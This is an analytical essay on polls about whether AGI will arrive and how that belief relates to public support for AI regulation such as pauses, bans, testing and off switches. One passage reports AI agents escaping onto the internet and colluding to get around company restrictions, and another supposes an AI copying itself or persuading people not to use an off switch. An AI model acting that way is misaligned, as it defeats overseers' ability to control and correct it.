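A person can hold both views without contradiction. People can lose control of things that are not intelligent at all, such as computer viruses, although this prediction was about AI too intellectually advanced to control. The views are easier to reconcile if "likely" is read loosely. Someone who sees a 40% chance of each outcome might call both "somewhat likely", and the two probabilities would add up to only 80%.

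Responses to the other three predictions suggest a simpler explanation. Majorities also thought it likely that AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can (64%), help to solve problems like cancer and climate change (60%) and destroy humanity (53%). Respondents leaned towards "likely" whatever the prediction was. Pollsters call this agreement bias. Some people tend to agree with any statement, especially if they have not thought about it before. This bias may also explain why support for and opposition to slowing AI added up to 108% in the Sentience Institute's survey. The prediction that AI will never surpass human intelligence also begins by saying that AI will continue to improve, which almost nobody would dispute, and some respondents may have been agreeing with that part.

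Agreement bias has limits, because people do reject a statement if it is stark enough. In a poll that ended on 1 June 2026, YouGov asked Americans about the claim that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

Many of the opinions in the Yahoo poll were also weak. When asked how likely it was that AI will never surpass human intelligence, two-thirds of respondents chose the middle answers, "somewhat likely" or "not very likely", while 22% chose "very likely" and 11% chose "not likely at all". A quarter thought it very likely that AI will escape human control. They and the 22% could be entirely different people, so perhaps no one with firm views contradicted themselves.

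The question had no "not sure" option, although other questions in the survey did. When asked whether AI would be good or bad for their own lives, 17% of the same respondents said they were not sure. At least some of them probably had no view on the long-run limits of machine intelligence either.

The same opinion can also produce opposite results in the Yahoo poll and the Swedish survey. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that superintelligent AI will escape human control. In the Swedish survey, she would have to answer that it will not happen, and the researchers would count her among the 66% who say "never". In the Yahoo poll, she could answer "somewhat likely" and be counted among the 63% who seem to expect it. GovAI's method would record her view as 40%.

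### Which humans, and what counts as intelligence

Polls often compare AI with "humans" or "human intelligence" without specifying which humans. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 43% of Americans said AI's thinking and reasoning are worse than those of humans, and only 17% said they are better. Seven weeks later, YouGov asked whether AI can think better or worse than "the average person", and 33% said better and 29% said worse. AI had not improved enough in seven weeks to explain the change, but the word "humans" may make people think of the best of humanity rather than someone average. Respondents also rated AI well above a high school student and slightly below the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

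Two poll respondents who expect the same technology could give different answers about whether AI will ever surpass human intelligence, because one may be comparing AI with a neighbour and the other with Einstein.

The word "intelligence" is just as ambiguous. In *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked Americans when an AI would first be "as smart as a human". They found that 55% expected this by the end of the 2030s and 28% thought it had already happened. But over 40% thought that an AI without emotions could not match human intelligence, so for them the question was partly about whether machines can have feelings. Many Americans doubt that AI has anything like a human inner life. In the June 2026 poll, 83% agreed with a statement, adapted from Pope Leo XIV, that AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean.

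A pollster would count anyone who answered "never" for that reason as a doubter, whatever work they expected AI to do.

### The robot question

YouGov has repeatedly asked people, in the same words, whether most robots are already more intelligent than humans, whether robots will be able to overtake humans in the future, or whether they never will. People can also answer "none of these" or "don't know". Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) lists eleven American rounds of the question between January 2021 and December 2025, each with just over 1,000 adults. Repeated questions like this are valuable because comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out.

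In two YouGov rounds, about a fifth of Britons said robots would never overtake humans. In one, 21% thought robots already had, 38% thought they would in time, and 20% thought they never would, rising to 26% among people over 55. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (October 2023) reported the other, in which 50% thought robots would overtake humans in the future, 19% thought they never would and 18% didn't know. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but the share answering "never" was almost the same in both, while the share expecting robots to overtake humans in the future was 12 points higher in the round reported in 2023.

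The format improves on the Yahoo poll by making respondents choose between opposing statements, so a habit of agreeing can't push them towards both, and by letting them say they don't know. The word "robots" is a drawback because it suggests a machine with a body. Some respondents may be thinking of robot vacuum cleaners, which get stuck under furniture, rather than AI models that prove theorems.

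### How common is doubt?

A reasonable guess is that about a fifth of people in Britain and the United States would choose "never" if a pollster gave them a fair list of answers. The British robot question gives 19% or 20%. In the Yahoo poll, 22% of Americans thought it very likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, between 15% and 23% thought something would prevent advanced AI, depending on how advanced the AI was. These questions measure different things, so their close agreement is partly luck. They all predate September 2026, when OpenAI's president announced that he thought AGI had arrived, and the share may have changed since.

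The Swedish figure of 72% fits this estimate better than it seems to. It is roughly the share of people who, if forced to choose, would guess that machines will not be able to do everything. Many of them would presumably have picked "more than 20 years" or "don't know" from a longer list. Swedes and Americans may still differ in their views, but only a survey that asked both the same question would show by how much.

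The hype view is harder to measure, because pollsters have mostly asked about related opinions. YouGov (2026) found that in February 2026, 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, while 22% thought the amount was about right and 4% too little. People who think AI is a bubble would choose "too much", but so would people who think AI is dangerously powerful or who fear for their jobs. In the same poll, 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The 54% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of people who hold one kind of hype view, that the investment is wasted, than as an estimate of that share.

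Low expectations of AI are a somewhat closer measure of doubt about AGI. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 12% of Americans thought AI would have no impact on their lives, and another 26% expected only a little. But some of that 38% might expect AI to transform other people's lives and not their own, for example because they are retired. In the same poll, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and people who thought the advances were mostly marketing would be unlikely to say that.

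### How to word a better question

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) offers a useful model for polls about AGI. It asked people for the percentage chance that an AI system with subjective experience "will never exist", and then to explain why such a system will or will not exist. The percentage separates people who are certain from those who only lean towards "never", and the explanation shows what kind of doubt they have.

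A question about AGI could combine this with a list of dates:

> Some people think AI will one day be able to do any work that people do on a computer, as well as a skilled professional and without supervision. Other people think AI will never be able to do this. Which is closest to your own view?
>
> - AI can already do this
> - AI will be able to do this within 5 years
> - AI will be able to do this in 5 to 20 years
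> - AI will be able to do this, but not for at least 20 years
> - AI will never be able to do this
> - I don't know

The question describes work instead of using the words "AGI", "intelligence" or "human-level", so it doesn't matter whether respondents think a machine can have feelings. It leaves out plumbing and bricklaying. It gives both opinions before asking for the respondent's own, which reduces agreement bias. The pollster can also reduce order effects by putting the doubting opinion first for a random half of the sample. "A skilled professional" is vague, but less so than "humans".

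Some pollsters dislike offering "I don't know" because it gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. They can recover some of the lost information by then asking, "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that AI will never be able to do this?" Someone who says "I don't know" and then answers 80% has a leaning worth recording. Pollsters should also ask respondents who chose "never" to explain why in their own words, because "Machines can't really understand anything", "the government will stop it" and "it's all marketing" are very different reasons.

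Pollsters need to ask about hype separately, since people can believe that AI companies exaggerate and still expect AGI. A poll could ask, "Do AI companies usually make their products sound more capable than they are, less capable than they are, or about as capable as they are?"

Both questions should come early in the survey, before any text about the risks of AI or the companies building it. The sample also has to be large. If a fifth of respondents choose "never", a poll of 1,000 people has 200 doubters, and the margin of error for that group is about 7 points. With 2,000 respondents, the margin falls to about 5 points, so the poll can detect a large difference in support for a particular rule but not a small one.

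## Which regulations depend on expecting AGI

Doubt about AGI weakens the case for some rules more than for others, because rules differ in how much good they would do if AGI never arrived. Simple algebra helps show who has reason to support each rule.

### A simple model of support

Suppose a person thinks AGI will arrive with probability *p*. Let *a* be the value they put on a rule if AGI never comes, after subtracting its costs, and let *b* be the value that AGI's arrival would add. They then expect the rule to be worth

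*a* + *p* · *b*

and they support it if the total is above zero.

For incident reporting, *a* is probably positive, because the value of learning about break-ins outweighs the burden of the paperwork. Suppose *a* is 3 and *b* is 10, with *b* larger because early warnings would matter far more if AGI were coming. A person who thinks AGI is impossible would value the rule at 3, while a person who gives AGI a 50% chance would value it at 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. Both support the rule, so a poll that offered only "support" and "oppose" would find no difference between them.

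For a pause in AI development, *a* is negative for many people, because a pause delays useful products and research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *a* is −8 and *b* is 40. A person then supports the pause if their *p* is above −*a*/*b* = 8/40, or 20%. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance values the pause at −4 and opposes it, while someone at 50% values it at 12 and supports it. So people can consistently support a pause while thinking that AGI will probably never come, and someone whose estimate drops from 90% to 50% would still support it.

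The threshold also depends on what people think AGI would do. If *b* were 400 because a person feared human extinction, a 2% chance of AGI would be enough to justify the same pause. Two people with identical timelines can therefore disagree about a pause because one fears extinction and the other fears unemployment.

For some people *b* is negative. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Someone who sees AI as such a race will dislike rules that slow American companies, and will dislike them more the closer they think superintelligence is. If that person put *a* at 3 and *b* at −10, they would stop supporting such rules once *p* rose above 30%, so doubt about AGI would make them more willing to regulate.

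For each rule, the relevant *p* is the chance that AGI arrives before the government could adopt the rule if it waited. Someone who feels sure AGI will arrive by 2070, but sees only a 5% chance of it in the next ten years, can reasonably put off supporting a pause. They have less reason to put off supporting a new regulatory agency, which would take years to build. The term *a* covers all AI short of AGI, including systems that don't exist yet. A person who thinks AGI is impossible but expects AI to become very good at hacking may value testing almost as much as someone who expects AGI.

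### From incident reports to a ban

A rule is AGI-dependent if its main justification fails without AGI, which in the model means *a* is zero or negative. Since *a* varies from person to person, the sorting below is only a rough guide to how people usually argue for each rule.

The case for incident reporting depends very little on expecting AGI, because serious incidents have already happened. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes one in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A reporting deadline would have done nothing during that time, so a reporting law probably needs to require monitoring as well.

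Liability applies to AI in much the same way as to cars or medicines, and the prospect of AGI strengthens the case for it less than one might expect. Fear of lawsuits makes companies more careful, but no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and no one could sue after human extinction.

Safety standards for AI agents don't depend on expecting AGI either. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct a federal agency to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying agents safely, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Companies already use these agents, though the bill's name may suggest science fiction.

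How much the case for independent testing relies on expecting AGI depends on what the testers look for. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models to the US Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. The libertarian magazine Reason reported that the department would collect data on the likelihood of threats to infrastructure, loss of control, and harm to civil liberties and labour markets. It would also have to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. Someone who doubts that AGI is possible could value most of this programme and consider the superintelligence assessment a waste of money.

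Off-switch rules can be useful even without AGI, just as emergency stop buttons have long been useful in factories. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on a poll, describes three layers of control that could serve as an off switch. Governments can control access to the specialised hardware that advanced AI needs, developers can withdraw or restrict a model already in use, and data centres can cut the power or the network connection. For today's AI, such measures are an inexpensive precaution against an agent that is doing damage. With AGI they would be far more valuable, but a guaranteed off switch would also be much harder to build, because a very capable AI might copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone not to use the switch.

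Limits on training depend more on expecting AGI. They usually apply to models trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, so they restrict a model for its size before anyone knows what it can do. That makes most sense to people who expect larger models to bring new dangers. But some limits on computing have other justifications. A bill published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes further laws. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and also sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have very dense power supplies or liquid cooling. People who live near such a site may support it because of their electricity bills, whatever they think of AGI.

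The case for a pause usually depends even more on expecting AGI, since a pause gives up the benefits of better AI to avoid dangers that are mostly in the future. The case for a ban on superintelligence depends on that expectation the most, because the ban prevents nothing if superintelligence is impossible.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bills often mix rules from both ends of this range. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on "advanced" AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that "advanced" means any system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully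 staffed and had clear rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thinks the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

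The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar first described it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that people can easily modify to do so. AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks is close to what most people mean by AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the ban as first described would have covered GPT-6 Astra.

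The bill sets a higher bar. Stan reports that it covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Much still depends on which humans the systems are compared with, as it does in polls.

The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). This part drew the strongest criticism. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

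Reason points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' account, then, the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

This reading is mostly convincing. The point about research is debatable, because today's models automate much but not all AI research, and a court would have to decide whether that counts. The point about hacking is harder to dispute, given this year's break-ins. Deception may be the broadest trait, since almost any chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to write a convincing lie.

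### Why oppose a ban on something impossible?

Suppose a law banned superintelligence and did nothing else. For a person certain that superintelligence is impossible, *a* and *p* would both be zero, so the law would have no value, but they would also have no reason to oppose it. A person who saw even a tiny chance of a dangerous superintelligence would have a reason to support it. In the model, people who think AGI is impossible are therefore indifferent to a measure that depends entirely on AGI, and if they oppose it, they must have some other reason.

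Reason's criticism describes such a case. If the ban covers existing systems, *a* is negative for anyone who finds those systems useful. A programmer who relies on an AI agent every day could lose a valuable tool even if they think superintelligence is a fantasy. Using invented numbers again, if this and similar losses made *a* equal to −5 and *b* were 50, the programmer would need to see at least a 10% chance of superintelligence before supporting the law.

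The same breadth could appeal to someone like Joel, who wants strict rules because AI companies oversell their products. A person who thinks current AI does more harm than good could support the bill because it would take current AI off the market, without believing any claims about superintelligence. So a poll on this bill would be a poor test of whether people expect AGI.

Reason reports that in November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that some Republicans might support it. A narrower ban has smaller downsides, which brings *a* closer to zero and lowers the probability at which people start to support it. But it would lose some supporters who only wanted to restrict existing AI.

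Gary Marcus, who disputed Nvidia's claim that AGI had arrived, opposes a ban on superintelligence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, posted on the day the proposal was announced, Marcus (2026) objects that it concentrates on hypothetical future risks to the exclusion of current ones. Someone who thought AGI impossible could agree, because a law against an imaginary danger uses up time that Congress could spend on real ones. But Marcus also says that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI would guarantee "leaving the US behind", which only makes sense if the research could achieve something.

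Marcus opposes the permanent ban, but he is open to a temporary pause, possibly lasting several years, and wants a federal AI agency. He quotes a proposal that he considers a better model for the ban, under which developers may build more capable and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they can control those systems. A poll that asked only about the permanent ban would wrongly count him as an opponent of AI safety regulation.

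### Support by type of rule

The AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, polled 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its poll is especially useful because the institute asked about many rules in several different ways. Quinnipiac University runs the Quinnipiac University Poll, and its schools of computing and business were involved in the September round. The table lists results from both polls, ordered roughly from the rule that depends least on expecting AGI to the one that depends most.

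| Rule | Support | Type of question | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | Support or oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 59% | Support or oppose | AI Policy Institute |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | Support or oppose | AI Policy Institute |
| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | Agree or disagree | AI Policy Institute |
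| Slowing down AI development | 47% | Choice of four | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Choice of four | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, against no regulation | 63% | Choice of two | AI Policy Institute |
| The same ban, against mandatory safety standards | 21% | Choice of two | AI Policy Institute |
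| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% | Agree or disagree | AI Policy Institute |

Support falls unevenly down the table, and the biggest drop, from 63% to 21%, is between two questions about the same ban. The ban would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, so it is effectively a pause. Voters preferred it to no regulation, but most chose mandatory standards when that was an option.

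Other polls fit this pattern. In the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 poll, 64% of Americans wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, almost the same share as preferred the temporary ban to no regulation. When Quinnipiac included "slow down" among the options, only 30% chose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on its own September poll, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. So roughly two-thirds of Americans will accept a pause when no milder option is offered, but between a fifth and a third will choose a pause when there is a milder option.

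The same thing happened with data centres, where the reasons for a ban are often local. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of respondents would ban local data centres if the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safety requirements and job protections.

The type of question matters too. The three statements that the institute asked voters to agree or disagree with, all about keeping AI under human control, got the highest support, between 82% and 86%. Agreement bias probably raised all three, so these results aren't good evidence that voters care more about off switches than about testing, which got 71% in a different format. Even in the support-or-oppose format, three similar proposals for checking AI before or around its release got 71%, 65% and 59%. None of them depends much on AGI, so wording alone can apparently move support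 by about 12 points.

*AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, shows a related problem. It found that 76% of Americans would require companies to prove their systems safe before release. Taken literally, that is stricter than mandatory testing, because a system can pass every test without being proved safe. But the item listed just before this one asked whether AI could be used dangerously, for instance to develop biological weapons or blackmail users.

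To find out whether a regulation's dependence on AGI itself lowers support, a pollster has to change only the technology and keep the strictness and format the same. The Future of Life Institute came close to this by asking separately about developing "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. For expert-level AI, 57% said that nobody should develop it ever, or until it is proven safe and controllable, compared with 64% for superhuman AI. More respondents wanted to hold back superhuman AI even though they thought it was further away. In the model's terms, their *b* rose by more than their *p* fell. The institute campaigns for such restrictions and described both technologies to respondents first, but that applies to both figures and so doesn't easily explain the gap.

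An autumn poll by AP-NORC, which is not a campaign group, found something similar. Fortune reports that about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation. The poll asked about priorities rather than rules, and respondents could call everything important without having to choose. Still, human control, a goal often associated with superintelligence, was about as popular as protecting workers, which concerns people's present jobs.

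Support falls when rules get stricter and respondents can choose a milder one. How much a rule depends on AGI seems to matter far less, at least to the public as a whole.

People also favour safety rules when nobody mentions AGI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose the one they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

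Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference was similarly strong for all three uses of AI, though in China it was too small to rule out chance. In the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between governments and companies as regulators. Lundgren and Tallberg tested only rules milder than a pause or a ban. AI for managing staff or predicting crime already exists, so a person can want it regulated without having an opinion about AGI.

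Many Americans also seem to worry most about dangers that don't require AGI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. For many of them, *a* may be positive even for a pause, because they would not much miss the products it delayed. Some of the 30% who would stop work on powerful AI may therefore think AGI will never exist.

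## Whether doubters support regulation less

No published survey appears to show whether people who think AGI will never exist, or people who think it is hype, support AI safety regulation less than everyone else. The nearest evidence suggests that support depends far more on whether people expect AI to do harm than on how capable they expect it to become. If so, doubters who see little harm in AI probably support regulation less than average, while those who see plenty probably don't.

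### The missing crosstab

Pollsters have had several chances to publish a comparison of support for regulation among doubters and other respondents. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll let respondents say that advanced AI would never exist and also asked them about a pause. But Bryson Gillette's report breaks support down by traits such as party, age, income and knowledge of AI, not by whether respondents thought the technology would ever arrive. This is normal practice, and the tables Morning Consult (2023) published from an early AI poll, about sixty pages of them, also break results down by demographics.

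The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey could better test whether doubters support regulation less. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the main paper on the survey, reports a median estimate of two years until AGI, excluding respondents who said it would never happen. The 2023 surveys also asked about slowing AI down and banning AGI that is smarter than humans, and the data are public. Where the same respondents answered both the timeline and policy questions, a researcher could quickly compare the "never" group with the rest. That would also test the Sentience Institute's expectation that short timelines mean more support for AI legislation.

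The research organisation Rethink Priorities came closest to a direct test. In April 2023 it asked 2,444 Americans how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, and an estimated 15% of US adults thought this "not at all likely". It also asked about a pause on some AI research and about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Its analysts then used regression to estimate how closely each answer was related to support when the other answers were held constant. Support for a pause rose with expected harm, worry, and the belief that AI could cause human extinction within 50 years. In discussing the two policies, the analysts do not mention beliefs about AI's intelligence. An appendix charts the correlations between all the AI questions, but these cover the whole sample and do not show how many of the people who answered "not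 at all likely" supported either policy.

The poll does provide indirect evidence on whether doubters support regulation less. People who expected AI to surpass human intelligence worried more about AI, but this belief predicted worry less strongly than expecting extinction did. Expecting more harm than good was the strongest predictor of the three.

Women and older people were more sceptical than others that AI would outsmart humans, and they were also more likely to support a pause. Groups can show this pattern even if individual doubters are less likely than other people to support a pause, so it doesn't establish that doubters favour one. Suppose 30% of women and 20% of men are doubters. Among women, 50% of doubters and 60% of the rest support a pause. Among men, 40% of doubters and 50% of the rest do. Women would then be more likely than men to be doubters and also more likely to support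 a pause, by 57% to 48%, even though doubters of either sex support it less than other people do.

### Expecting harm and expecting power

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US citizens from February and March 2026. Respondents said what impact they expected AI to have on the country over the next ten years, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it.

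| Expected impact of AI | Share of respondents | Government has done "too little" |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 22% | 83% |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% |
| Very positive | 7% | 43% |

The most optimistic group had only about 90 people, so its margin of error is around 13 points, but a 40-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even in this group, almost nobody thought the government had done too much, and 53% chose "about the right amount".

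The strongest optimists want regulation less than the group in the middle of the table does, although people at both ends presumably expect AI to change the country a great deal. This suggests that expecting a big change isn't enough to make people want regulation.

It is harder to say where doubters fit in, because none of the answers was that AI would have little impact. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype might have chosen "equally positive and negative", which would put them in a group where 57% wanted more regulation. They might also have chosen "very negative", because they expect a crash when the AI bubble bursts or think employers will replace staff with software that doesn't work.

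German data suggest that many people expect little from AI but fear it greatly. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. They estimate that 64% of people who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier also strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. A pollster who measured doubt by asking whether AI is useful would therefore find doubters more fearful on average, but this question would capture only some of the hype view and little of the belief that AGI is impossible.

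### What predicts support

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used mid-2023 AIMS survey answers from 1,099 US adults to find which attitudes go with support for slowing AI down and for banning some kinds of advanced AI. Perceived risk was by far the best predictor. They measured it by how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI is likely to cause human extinction and may harm them personally, people in the USA and future generations.

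The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Among people with the same demographics and levels of trust, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for a slowdown and 0.59 higher on support for bans. Demographics and exposure to AI explained 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI itself raised this to 20% to 28%, and then adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

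The regression did not include belief that AGI is possible as a predictor. However, only one of the four risk questions, the one about extinction, has much to do with AGI, so two people who are equally sure that AI won't cause extinction can still differ a lot in their average risk rating and in how much regulation they want. Suppose Marta and Joel, the hypothetical voters who both think AGI is hype, both answer 1 to that question. On the other three, Marta answers 2 because she thinks AI is harmless, and Joel answers 6 because of what he has seen in his hospital. Marta's average is 1.75, far below the sample's mean of 4.56, while Joel's is 4.75, slightly above it. If they were otherwise alike, the regression would predict that Joel supports a slowdown by about 1.4 points more than Marta on the seven-point scale.

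Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, probably makes perceived risk look like a stronger predictor of support than it is. All four risk questions and all three questions about bans were statements to agree or disagree with, so the bias would raise scores on both. One of the three statements about a slowdown was worded against regulation, which partly offsets the bias. This may be partly why perceived risk predicted support for a slowdown less strongly than support for bans.

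Perceived risk also mattered when Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". With other traits held constant, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 points higher than those who didn't. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

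Support was lowest among people who rated AI as neither more of a risk nor more of an opportunity, at 0.21 points below those who saw it as an opportunity. This middle group probably includes some doubters, since the scale has no better option for someone who thinks AI won't amount to much. But people who choose the middle answer to everything would also be in this group, and they would be neutral about regulation too. About 39% of respondents failed a fairly demanding attention check, so inattention could easily explain the lower support.

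Fear seems to matter much less in the German study, in which 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that links each answer to the few others that best predict it. They gave each predictor a score meant to be the percentage of the variation in support that it explains. Opinion of the European Union's AI rules scored 32.9%, voting intention 13.4%, and fear that AI will become uncontrollable 0.4%.

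These scores look too high. Support for legal requirements was 93% among people who thought the proposed EU rules were not strict enough, 92% among those who thought them appropriate, 88% among those who didn't know and 73% among those who thought them too strict. Applying the study's formula to these percentages gives about 4.5%, not 32.9%. The published scores may be shares of only the variation that the model can predict. If so, they would still rank the predictors correctly. The top predictor is also not very informative, because people who find the proposed rules too strict can be expected to support regulation less.

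Fear scored low partly because nearly everyone wanted some legal requirements. Combining the model's percentages puts support at about 91% among people who strongly feared uncontrollable AI and 88% among those who strongly rejected the fear. The fearful group was more likely to want stricter rules, with 48% saying the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of the other group. Those who rejected the fear are not all doubters, because some may expect an AGI that obeys its owners. Still, their high support for legal requirements is what one would expect for a mild rule whose value doesn't depend on AGI.

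### Trust in AI companies

People with the hype view tend to distrust AI companies, and in the AIMS data, distrust went with more support for regulation. Bullock and colleagues found that people one standard deviation higher on trust in AI companies were 0.27 standard deviations lower on support for a slowdown and 0.11 lower on support for bans. After they accounted for perceived risk, the first figure fell to 0.14 and the link with bans disappeared. In the seven-country survey, by contrast, people with high trust in technology companies were slightly more likely to say that AI requires regulation, by 0.13 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The German analysis had no measure of trust in companies.

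The findings most likely differ because the researchers asked about different policies. A person who trusts AI companies can agree that AI requires regulation, especially if they expect the companies to help write it, and still oppose a law that slows those companies down. Some of Lundgren and Tallberg's other results support this explanation, because trust seems to have affected who people wanted to write the rules more than whether they wanted any. When respondents chose between proposals, those with high trust in technology companies only slightly preferred rules written by governments to rules written by the companies, while other respondents had a stronger preference for governments.

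The questions about trust also differed. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in technology companies in general. Bullock and colleagues also asked whether the creators of large language models put safety before profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. Someone who answers yes to both has already given a reason to think a slowdown is unnecessary. One study covered only the United States, while the other covered countries as different as China and Brazil.

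For a doubter like Joel, the American results imply that distrust of companies increases support for a slowdown but has no clear effect on support for a ban. They also imply that this increase only partly offsets the effect of low perceived risk. If a doubter is one standard deviation below average on both trust in companies and perceived risk, the distrust raises their predicted support for a slowdown by 0.14 standard deviations and the low perceived risk reduces it by 0.49, leaving it 0.35 below average.

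The seven-country results imply that Joel's distrust would make little difference to whether he thinks AI needs regulation, but that he would be keener than most to have governments write the rules. The German results can't show how his distrust would affect his views. They suggest only that he would probably want some legal requirements, as most people did, and that his opinion of the rules already on offer would predict this better than his fear of losing control of AI.

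### What toplines can prove

Even when pollsters publish only overall results, arithmetic can put limits on how the answers to two questions overlap. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 25% of Americans were unconcerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (14% were "not so concerned" and 11% "not concerned at all"). In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 9% opposed them.

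For every 100 people in the sample, 25 were unconcerned and 14 did not support the standards. Even if all 14 were among the unconcerned, the other 11 unconcerned people must have supported the standards, so support among the unconcerned was at least 44%. Only nine people opposed the standards, so at most nine of the 25 unconcerned people, or 36%, opposed them. More generally, if *A* percent of a sample belong to a group and *S* percent support a rule, at least *A* + *S* − 100 percent must do both, as long as this number is above zero.

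| Group | Share of sample | Supported standards | Opposed standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconcerned about human survival | 25% | 44% to 100% | 0% to 36% |
| "Not concerned at all" | 11% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 82% |
| Little or no trust in leaders of AI companies | 74% | 81% to 100% | 0% to 12% |

The method shows almost nothing about the people who were "not concerned at all". All eleven of them could be among the fourteen who did not support the standards, and nine of the eleven could be opponents. These respondents are the most likely to think that dangerous superintelligence is absurd, so they are the group that matters most here.

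Even the range for all unconcerned people allows opposite conclusions. If only 44% of them supported the standards, all concerned people did, a gap of 56 points. If all unconcerned people supported the standards, support among concerned people could have been as low as 81%, which would make the unconcerned more supportive.

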